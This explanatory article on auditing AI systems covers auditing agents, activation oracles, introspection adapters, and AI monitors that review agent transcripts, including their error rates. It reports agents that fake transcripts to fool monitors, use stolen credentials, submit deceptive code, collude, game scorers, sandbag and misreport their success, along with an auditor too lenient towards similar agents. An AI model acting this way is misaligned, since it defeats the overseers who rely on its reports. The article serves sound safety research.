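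The second tool worked especially well on a target that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, because it had no reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. When the target had to write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they were from Anthropic, as users had in its training conversations. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of this target and 15 of 16 on another.

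Petri is an auditing agent that turns short descriptions of situations into long conversations with the target. The team ran each of its 106 standard situations three times. A judge scored the conversations for worrying or bizarre behaviour, and the investigator could read summaries of the top 50. The summaries made the investigator slightly worse overall but better at finding some behaviours. It identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but a bias towards animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Most of the standard situations give the target a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 behaviours. An auditor who wrote situations for other kinds of fault might find more with Petri.

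Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity did less well than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that ConceptScope uses to find recurring patterns in pictures, gave little benefit for any group of targets, though they helped in individual cases. For example, one target expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On one version of it, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and eight times after a sparse autoencoder showed it patterns related to AI governance. Two of the prompting tools each led to 15 successes on the same target.

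### How the behaviour got into the target

The success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, but 22.2% for targets that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On this hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered the agent's success rate.

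The best tool, text completion with varied prompts, shows the same split. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two groups trained on demonstrations. This gap is plausible because a target trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may repeat their contents when continuing a text. A chatbot that learned to flatter because users rated flattering replies highly might have no such documents to repeat.

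Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a future model might acquire a dangerous behaviour, so they recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of target. Even their hardest targets may be easier to audit than real ones, because deliberate training on one narrow behaviour can leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that emerges gradually.

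### When the evidence is there and the agent still fails

The team also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and traced it to how the agents investigated.

Although the simple version of text completion was useful, agents never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's reply with words it would probably have produced anyway. Automatic prompts solve this problem because one request from the agent produces many varied tests.

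Other tools produced plausible but false leads. Steering towards honesty adds a direction to the target's internal activity. The steered targets often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agents then investigated it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself.

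The agents did not always reach the right hypothesis, even with good evidence. For the target that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found a pattern for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the target was writing code to fit the tests. Another target becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

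Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown one from the same evidence. A developer who tests a tool on a fault they already know about will therefore overestimate how much the tool helps an auditor. Stronger agents may close part of this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026.

### Putting internal activity into words

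A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of patterns to interpret. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about a target's internal activity, gives an answer in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target. They run the target on a prompt and record its activity in one layer as a list of vectors. The oracle then receives a question, preceded by a placeholder for each vector. At each placeholder, a program changes the oracle's own activity h to

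h + |h| × v / |v|,

where v is the recorded vector and |h| is the length of h. If h has length 10, the program adds a vector of length 10 that points in the direction of v. The oracle learns to use this information from about a million examples. Some ask about the instructions a target has received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require the oracle to predict the words before or after the recorded passage.

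The researchers tested oracles on targets that help a user guess a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. Asking an oracle a question is also much simpler than following the earlier methods' multi-step procedures. In *AuditBench*, activation oracles were among the best tools that use internal activity. With their help, the agent identified the target that is sceptical of AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

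The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no questions with known answers for its main training. One language model, V, describes a vector in words, and another, R, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the error

|h − R(V(h))|²,

where h is now the target's activity. A description that leaves out something important makes h harder to recover. In the repeated auditing game, agents with this tool could find the hidden objective without seeing any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of its activity then mentioned known biases of reward models. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, but it helped them see what the habits had in common.

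### Do the descriptions add anything?

An oracle can give a right answer without revealing anything new about the target. If it can reconstruct the prompt from the target's activity, it can simply answer from the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared descriptions generated from a target's activity with what a language model can work out from the target's input alone. For some tasks, the descriptions did not seem to add anything.

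A better test is to ask about something that appears nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained targets on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained models, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles recovered some knowledge that was only in the targets' weights. But the open targets were right more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly, so an oracle is useful mainly when the target won't answer.

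Invented answers are a more serious problem for an auditor. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often guess wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training data and other parts of the method. The resulting oracle gave less vague answers and invented fewer details, but it still invented them often.

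Repetition is a useful check on an auditor's claims. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle the same question ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions got an accepted answer. Descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder tend to be right about the theme of a text and wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true, but the team could check this only for claims about the text. Nobody has a record of what a model "believes" to check against, so an auditor needs other evidence for claims about a model's beliefs.

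### Adapters that make a model describe itself

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that an auditor adds to the target before asking it about unusual behaviour. The adapter is meant to make the target describe its general habits, whereas an oracle describes the target's activity at a particular moment.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. For example, one variant downplays fire risks, and another adds errors when a user asks it to correct spelling. The team then trained a single adapter on the variants so that each would describe its own behaviour. The adapter could not memorise one answer, because the right answer depended on the variant it was attached to. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

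With this tool, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best other tool that uses internal activity. The adapter was not trained on the benchmark's 56 models, but it produced a correct description at least occasionally for 50 of them.

The adapter's lead over other tools may be smaller than it looks. After first releasing *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some targets continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. A bug had put a user's message in place of the reply in an average of 11.2% of the examples used for the stronger training against confessions. They retrained the affected targets and repeated their experiments, and their best tool now reaches 58.0%. The comparison by Shenoy and colleagues appears to use the earlier figures, so the adapter's 59% can't be compared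 directly with the 58.0% until someone tests the adapter on the corrected targets.

The adapter brought out 16 of the 52 preferences in a rebuilt version of the model from the 2025 game, compared with two when the researchers questioned the model without it. But the model's answers never mentioned its objective of getting high scores from reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work that out.

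Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter has a high false positive rate. When they attached it to models without the behaviours it had trained on, it often produced descriptions of those behaviours. They also tested it on two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on certain tests. These models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. The sandbagging models were therefore only about twice as likely to give such a reply.

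Another limitation is that the adapter learns from variants of one original model and is best at reporting changes from that model. In a test with two behaviours, targets described their own behaviour correctly in 22% and 26% of replies when the researchers had planted it after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when it was already in the original model. An adapter may therefore suit a company that wants to check many customised versions of a model better than one that wants to check the original.

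### Testing a suspicion by training

If an auditor already suspects a behaviour, it can check how easily the target learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published this approach in November. They train a target on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less change to show it openly. Their measure is

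behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training.

A ratio near 1 means limited training was enough. The team compares it with the ratio for other models, or for other behaviours in the same model, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others.

In a first test, researchers trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody was checking the replies, and five sound models for comparison. Ten prompting techniques drew out the bad behaviour about equally often from both groups. After limited training, however, each affected model showed its behaviour more strongly than its sound counterpart. The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the original they were based on, using examples that only resembled the planted behaviour. The researchers had chosen these seven because they showed their behaviour clearly, so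 the method remains untested on harder cases.

The approach also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the trainable weights change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false reports about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

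This method doesn't require the auditor to guess which circumstances trigger the behaviour, but it doesn't reveal them either. Like a fixed list of concepts, it can test only for behaviours for which someone has supplied examples. The team has not established how often it misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

### Audits of models before release

Companies already use investigator agents on models they plan to release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested this practice in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) by giving a person and an auditing agent five models to examine. Three were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and two were harmless. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and did not flag the harmless models. Two harmless models are too few to estimate a false positive rate, because even an auditor that wrongly flags 30% of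 harmless models would clear both about half the time. The result also doesn't apply to a saboteur that conceals its aims.

An audit of an ordinary model may trace a strange behaviour to a mundane cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to one such conversation, its descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team changed this to champagne, so that word alone could not explain the mistake. The descriptions led the team to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

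## How reliable are AI auditors that read other agents' records?

Once a company deploys agents, an auditor can also read their transcripts, which record what each agent did and often the reasoning it wrote. There are usually far too many transcripts for people to read.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examine the records, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

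The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 30 years to read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed sub-agents. The work used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

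### Warnings from the investigators

The analysing agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Their reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Spot checks were difficult because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

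The investigators also found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another instance of Sol review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

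The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception either. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators also could not fully trust the records. The attacking agents believed that a model would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the command shown was not the one the agent had run. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a good enough forgery would look like an ordinary transcript.

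Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysing agents' errors. They also say an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. They can't say how often the agents were wrong, because nobody has the correct answers for those transcripts.

### Transcripts with known answers

To measure an auditor's error rates, researchers need transcripts that people have already judged. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them, finding 1,014 sound and labelling the other 1,676 with at least one behaviour that could distort a test of the model's abilities. METR presumes the remaining transcripts are sound but estimates that 6% are not, so it tested auditors only on the reviewed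 ones.

The tests covered reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. One agent, told to speed up a program that trains a model, skipped the training and submitted the original model. MALT contains 103 transcripts in which agents reward hacked without being prompted to.

METR found no severe, naturally occurring cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it created most of its examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, give up or refuse, and to avoid getting caught. The agent often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit out the mentions. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

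The auditor reads each transcript in chunks and gives a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The user then picks a threshold and flags transcripts that score above it. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more transcripts that contain none. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking figure is based on only 103 examples, so it could easily be off by six percentage points.

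In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept close to METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

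### Which cases the auditors missed

Some of the misses were surprisingly simple. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the scoring program's clock so that a second looked like a thousandth of a second. It even wrote a code comment about shrinking the time the scorer measured. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Like some of the investigators in *AuditBench*, it had the evidence but failed to use it. METR expects better prompts and stronger models to prevent many such errors, and Hall and Thompson's results are consistent with that.

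Sandbagging is harder to catch because it may leave no trace in what the agent does. An agent that makes a plausible mistake on purpose looks just like a weaker agent that makes it by accident. Hiding the agent's written reasoning made the auditors clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. It made little difference when the agent gamed the scoring, which it has to do somewhere in its code or commands, though METR had few examples to compare. To find sandbagging, an auditor might have to compare results across many tasks, and METR thinks some of it can't be detected from transcripts at all.

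The 80% figure is probably too optimistic for real sandbagging. METR says its instructed examples are often obvious, and an agent with something to hide may not write that it wants to sabotage the task. When METR rewrote the reasoning to be vaguer, shorter or multilingual, the auditors did about as well as before, but the agents had not chosen these disguises themselves.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could question the models, examine their internal activity or train them further, but could not reliably tell which were sandbagging. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model too well.

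### Why most flags can be wrong

When few transcripts are bad, an auditor with a 5% false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad. An auditor that catches 80% of the bad ones flags 800 of those 1,000. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 good ones, which is 4,950. Only 800 of its 5,750 flags, or about 14%, are correct. The table shows how this share depends on how common the problem is.

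| Bad transcripts in 100,000 | Bad ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

This problem is easy to overlook in a test like MALT. Because 62% of the reviewed transcripts are bad, 96% of the flags from an auditor with the same error rates would be correct.

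The lower rows of the table are more realistic for ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% severe cases of overstating success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the tests as converted. The rate of such cases may be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the rate is falling, a smaller share of an auditor's flags will be right, even if the auditor is as good as before.

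For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% if 1% of transcripts are bad, and to 0.08% if one in 1,000 is bad. MALT is too small to confirm the lower rate, because an auditor that achieved it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 1,014 sound transcripts on average.

A company that raises the threshold will get fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. METR also found that auditors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves few useful thresholds. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested do not seem feasible where catching nearly every case is very important.

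Training can make an auditor's false alarms more or less common. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors that question a target model. When they rewarded an auditor for conversations that looked worrying, or for naming a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations worked better, but the false positive rate stayed low only when training also included targets with nothing planted in them.

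### Estimating how common a problem is

An auditor that is wrong about most of its flags can still help a company estimate how many of its transcripts are bad. If p is the share of bad transcripts, then

share flagged = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate).

In the example with 1% bad transcripts, the auditor flags 5,750 of 100,000, or 5.75%, so

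p = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01.

The company knows roughly how many false alarms to expect and can subtract them, though it still doesn't know which 1,000 transcripts are bad. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

The correction works only if both error rates are known and stable. When misbehaviour is rare, the false positive rate matters most. If the company assumes 5% but the true rate has risen to 6%, the auditor will flag 6,740 transcripts and the estimate will be 2.3% instead of 1%. If the true rate has fallen to 4%, the estimate will be negative. An error in the catch rate changes the estimate much less. If the auditor catches 70% of bad transcripts instead of 80%, the estimate will still be 0.87%.

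Errors of this size are realistic, because a false positive rate of 5% measured on 1,014 sound transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which becomes 1.8 points in the estimate of p. A company that relied on MALT alone could not distinguish a problem in 1% of its transcripts from no problem. It would need about 29,000 sound transcripts to reduce the margin for the false positive rate to a quarter of a point. Hall and Thompson call the auditors extremely useful for estimating prevalence, but this is easier to defend for common problems. If 20% of transcripts are bad, the same rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 6% raises the estimate only to 21%.

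A company also cannot assume that the rates it measured on old transcripts apply to new ones. A new model's transcripts may look more suspicious even when it has done nothing wrong, for instance because it tries more unusual solutions, and its misbehaviour may be subtler.

### Do models favour their own work?

An auditor may also be biased in favor of certain agents. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. This finding is about work quality, not misconduct, but a model that overrates its own reports might also be too lenient when it audits its own transcripts or those of a closely related model.

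There is little direct evidence about AI auditors that judge models from their own developer. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's model Sol gave charitable accounts of OpenAI agents. But no other company's model read the same transcripts, so Sol may give charitable accounts of any agent whose reasoning it reads at length.

METR tested whether telling an auditor which model produced a transcript affects how well it detects sandbagging, and found no difference. This suggests that the name alone doesn't matter much, but an auditor might still recognise a familiar style. Auditors based on Claude did rather poorly on MALT, where all the instructed sandbagging came from a Claude model. METR suspects this was because it used the same prompt for every auditor without adapting it, rather than because of favouritism. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study the question.

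A proper test for favouritism needs auditors and agents from at least two companies. Suppose company A's auditor catches 70% of the misbehaviour by A's agents and 80% of the misbehaviour by B's. If B's auditor catches 75% for A's agents and 85% for B's, then A's agents are harder for both auditors to catch, and there is no sign of favouritism. If B's auditor instead catches 85% for A's agents and 75% for B's, each auditor does worse on its own company's agents, which would be good evidence of bias. Both auditors would need the same false positive rate on each company's agents, since an auditor can catch more simply by flagging more.

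### Checking the auditor

The most useful safeguard is for people to read a random sample of transcripts, including some the auditor did not flag. If they read only flagged transcripts, they can learn how many flags are right but not what the auditor missed. They should also judge each transcript themselves before reading the auditor's explanation, because a wrong explanation can sound thorough, as o4-mini's did in the altered-clock case.

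The sample of unflagged transcripts has to be large. In the example with 1% bad transcripts, the auditor leaves 94,250 unflagged, of which 200 are bad. A random sample of 500 would contain one bad transcript on average, and none about a third of the time. Even if the sample contained none, the auditor could still have missed more than 500 bad transcripts in the whole collection. A sample of 3,000 would contain about six bad transcripts, enough for a rough estimate.

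A company should repeat these checks whenever it changes the agents or the auditor. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge of freelance work that its developers had calibrated on earlier models, and concludes that human judges are still necessary. In the paper's example of work that could fool a careless judge, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model.

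The other safeguard is a second auditor from a different developer, which is less likely to share a bias towards the first developer's models. Counting only the transcripts that both auditors flag can also reduce false alarms. Suppose each auditor catches 80% of bad transcripts with 5% false positives, and their errors are independent. Together they flag 640 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and only about 248 of the 99,000 sound ones, so 72% of their joint flags are right, compared with 14% for one auditor. Real auditors will do less well, since shared data and training methods may lead models to make the same mistakes, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns. Counting only joint flags also misses 360 bad transcripts instead of 200, so it suits a company with few human reviewers but not one that has to catch nearly every case.

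## When does an audit miss a real failure?

A company can estimate what an auditor missed in a set of transcripts by having people read a sample of the ones the auditor didn't flag. This check can't reveal a failure that never occurred in the transcripts, or one that the human readers also wouldn't recognise. If an audit reports nothing, the target may be sound, or the audit may have missed a failure at some step.

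For an audit to report a real failure, the failure must occur in the material the auditor examines, and the auditor's concepts must be able to express it. The auditor must then perceive the concept correctly in individual cases, the pattern must stand out statistically, and the auditor must include it in the report. The chance of detection is

P(occurs) × P(expressible) × P(perceived) × P(stands out) × P(reported),

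where each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose the first four probabilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, and the auditor reports everything that stands out. The chance of detection is their product, about 0.40, although no single step fails more than 30% of the time. If the auditor leaves out a quarter of what stands out, the chance falls to 0.30. A developer gains most by improving the weakest step. With full reporting, improving vocabulary from 0.7 to 1 would raise the chance of detection from 0.40 to 0.58, while improving perception from 0.9 to 1 would raise it only to 0.45.

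### Failures that are not in the data

If a failure affects one image in 2,000, a random test set of 1,000 images has a 61% chance of containing no affected images, since (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61. The auditor needs about 6,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and one isn't enough to show a pattern. With a minimum group size of ten, as in HiBug2, the auditor needs about 31,000 images for the same chance of seeing ten. More images from the same source won't help if the failure depends on something that never occurs there, such as a camera the clinic doesn't own.

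Csurka and colleagues audited a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. The model had learned from pictures of European cities in daylight and clear weather, and the audit used more varied scenes. In one experiment, five sentences on their list described real failure conditions: tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. Two versions of their method found four of the five, and the other two found three. All four missed the buses because too few pictures in the groups showed one.

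A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so an audit may miss a failure that is common in ordinary use, however many questions the auditor asks. For instance, Kane and colleagues' targets misbehaved only when nobody seemed to be checking, and prompting alone did not distinguish them from sound models. An auditor can build more realistic tests from real conversations, and it can read records of ordinary use. It should also report how often the target mentioned being tested, though a target may detect a test without mentioning it.

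### Generating the missing cases

An auditor can also make the inputs that a test set lacks. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale for image generators, which are easy to test this way because their input is just a sentence. It combined 758 things, such as "dog" or "tower", with 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. The generator being tested drew 25 pictures for each combination, and another AI model chose from a short list what each picture showed. A combination counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of these answers matched the request. If "dog" alone failed, the program skipped every other combination containing "dog", such as "jumping dog", so the final list contained only the simplest failures.

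An audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, tested 439,467 combinations and found 247,430 failures. The generator failed on 162 of the 758 objects by themselves. When it attempted an object with one attribute, it failed on 84% of the combinations. The search required about 11 million pictures, but it covered only one object at a time with at most two attributes, so it could not find failures that need two objects, such as a cat beside a dog. The AI judge agreed with people on 96% of the objects but on only 84% to 86% of the attributes, so some of the reported failures may be the judge's mistakes.

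Auditing a classifier is harder because the auditor relies on an image generator to make its test pictures. Chen and colleagues found that the things and attributes their target generator drew badly tended to be rare in its training data. Cases missing from a test set are often rare in that data too. When the team asked another generator, SDXL Turbo, for a paper helicopter, it drew a paper aeroplane. An auditor that asks for a rare case and gets a common one may conclude that the classifier handles the rare case well. Someone should therefore check a sample of the generated pictures before trusting an audit that finds no failures.

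### Causes without a name

An audit can miss a failure that occurs often in the test data if no phrase describes its cause. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays.

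Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks did this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. The networks still did well on images filtered until no anatomy was recognisable. In most cases, one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole. When the team covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. The team could not identify any image feature that explained the result.

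A diagnostic model that picked up the same signal might make more errors on one group of patients, and an auditor would have no phrase to describe the cause. If the hospital had recorded the patients' race, the auditor could still detect the failure by counting errors for each group, which doesn't require knowing which pixels matter.

If the only problem is that the list of phrases is too short, an auditor can generate more phrases from the images themselves. Csurka and colleagues considered captioning every test image and merging the captions into their list. They judged that this would take too many resources, since someone would have to repeat it for each new set of images and remove the duplicates.

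Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we need new words for AI models' concepts because models divide up the world differently from people. Even a familiar label such as "sentiment" may fit a model's concept badly. In a demonstration, they added new words to a language model and trained only the vectors for those words. One of the words came to represent the model's own notion of a good answer. They also cite work in which four top chess players learned concepts that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, so people can learn at least some machine concepts.

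When no phrase fits a group of errors well, an auditor could borrow this idea and give the group a made-up name and a set of example pictures. A developer who saw "pattern 12" beside photographs of inked skin would probably recognise the ink, whereas the term "purpura" in the audit by Janizek and colleagues suggested bleeding. Somebody would still have to work out what the pattern is, because a new name only makes it easier to refer to.

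### What the auditor cannot see

An audit can miss a failure even when its list includes the right phrase, if the auditor can't tell which pictures the phrase fits. For example, TCAV could not reliably detect a slight blur even when researchers gave it that concept.

Image-text models are particularly bad at handling descriptions of what is absent from a picture. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025), CLIP had to choose among four descriptions of a picture. On one dataset, it was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when the correct description said that something was absent. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. CLIP places "a dog" and "no dog" at almost the same point in its vector space. Larger models did no better. Two medical image-text models also lost accuracy,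 by 15.8% and 33.2%, when the questions contained a negation.

An auditor that uses CLIP to search for "a car without visible wheels" may collect cars with wheels. A better approach is to score the pictures for "wheels" and examine those with low scores. The auditor could also ask yes-or-no questions of a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) note in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that such models usually answer simple questions of this kind well.

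In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the way people write captions. People rarely mention what a picture doesn't show. The team estimates that in LAION-2B, a collection of web images used to train open versions of CLIP, only 0.1% of captions mention something absent and 0.1% describe where one thing is in relation to another. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black". More training data and larger models barely improved the results on negation. But when the team asked people to mention absent things, 52% of their captions did, compared with 2% under ordinary instructions.

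Models used for medical audits may have a similar gap. Captions of textbook photographs usually name the disease and its signs, but probably rarely mention the ruler or the lighting. A model trained on such captions may therefore be weakest at recognizing the features that most often turn out to be shortcuts.

Newer multimodal models also have blind spots. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% in at least one of three attempts, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. These scores exaggerate everyday failure rates because the team removed questions that the models already answered well. In one picture, four leading models misread the misprint "cirto" in a speech bubble as "Grito" or "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all of their attempts. An auditor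 that also sees what it expects may miss an unusual detail that misled the model it is auditing.

### When auditors share blind spots

A second auditor helps only if it catches some failures that the first one misses. Before their final update, Su and colleagues found that on 16% of their questions, all eight models failed every attempt. If the models failed independently, at roughly their actual rates, all eight would fail together on less than 2% of the questions. Some of the excess arises because certain questions are harder for every model.

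The models also fail in similar ways. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions that require a quick inference from a picture or video, such as whether a car will fit into a parking space. People got 93.1% right and the best model got 53.6%. Across the questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason, such as overlooking the same kind of visual cue.

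Text models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A developer who picks the two strongest auditors may therefore get two that miss similar failures.

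Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same yes-or-no error. Applied to auditors that miss a share m₁ and m₂ of all faults, it is

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The correlation ρ is 0 if the auditors' misses are unrelated. If both auditors miss the same number of faults, ρ is 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. The table shows what the second auditor adds when each misses 40% of the faults.

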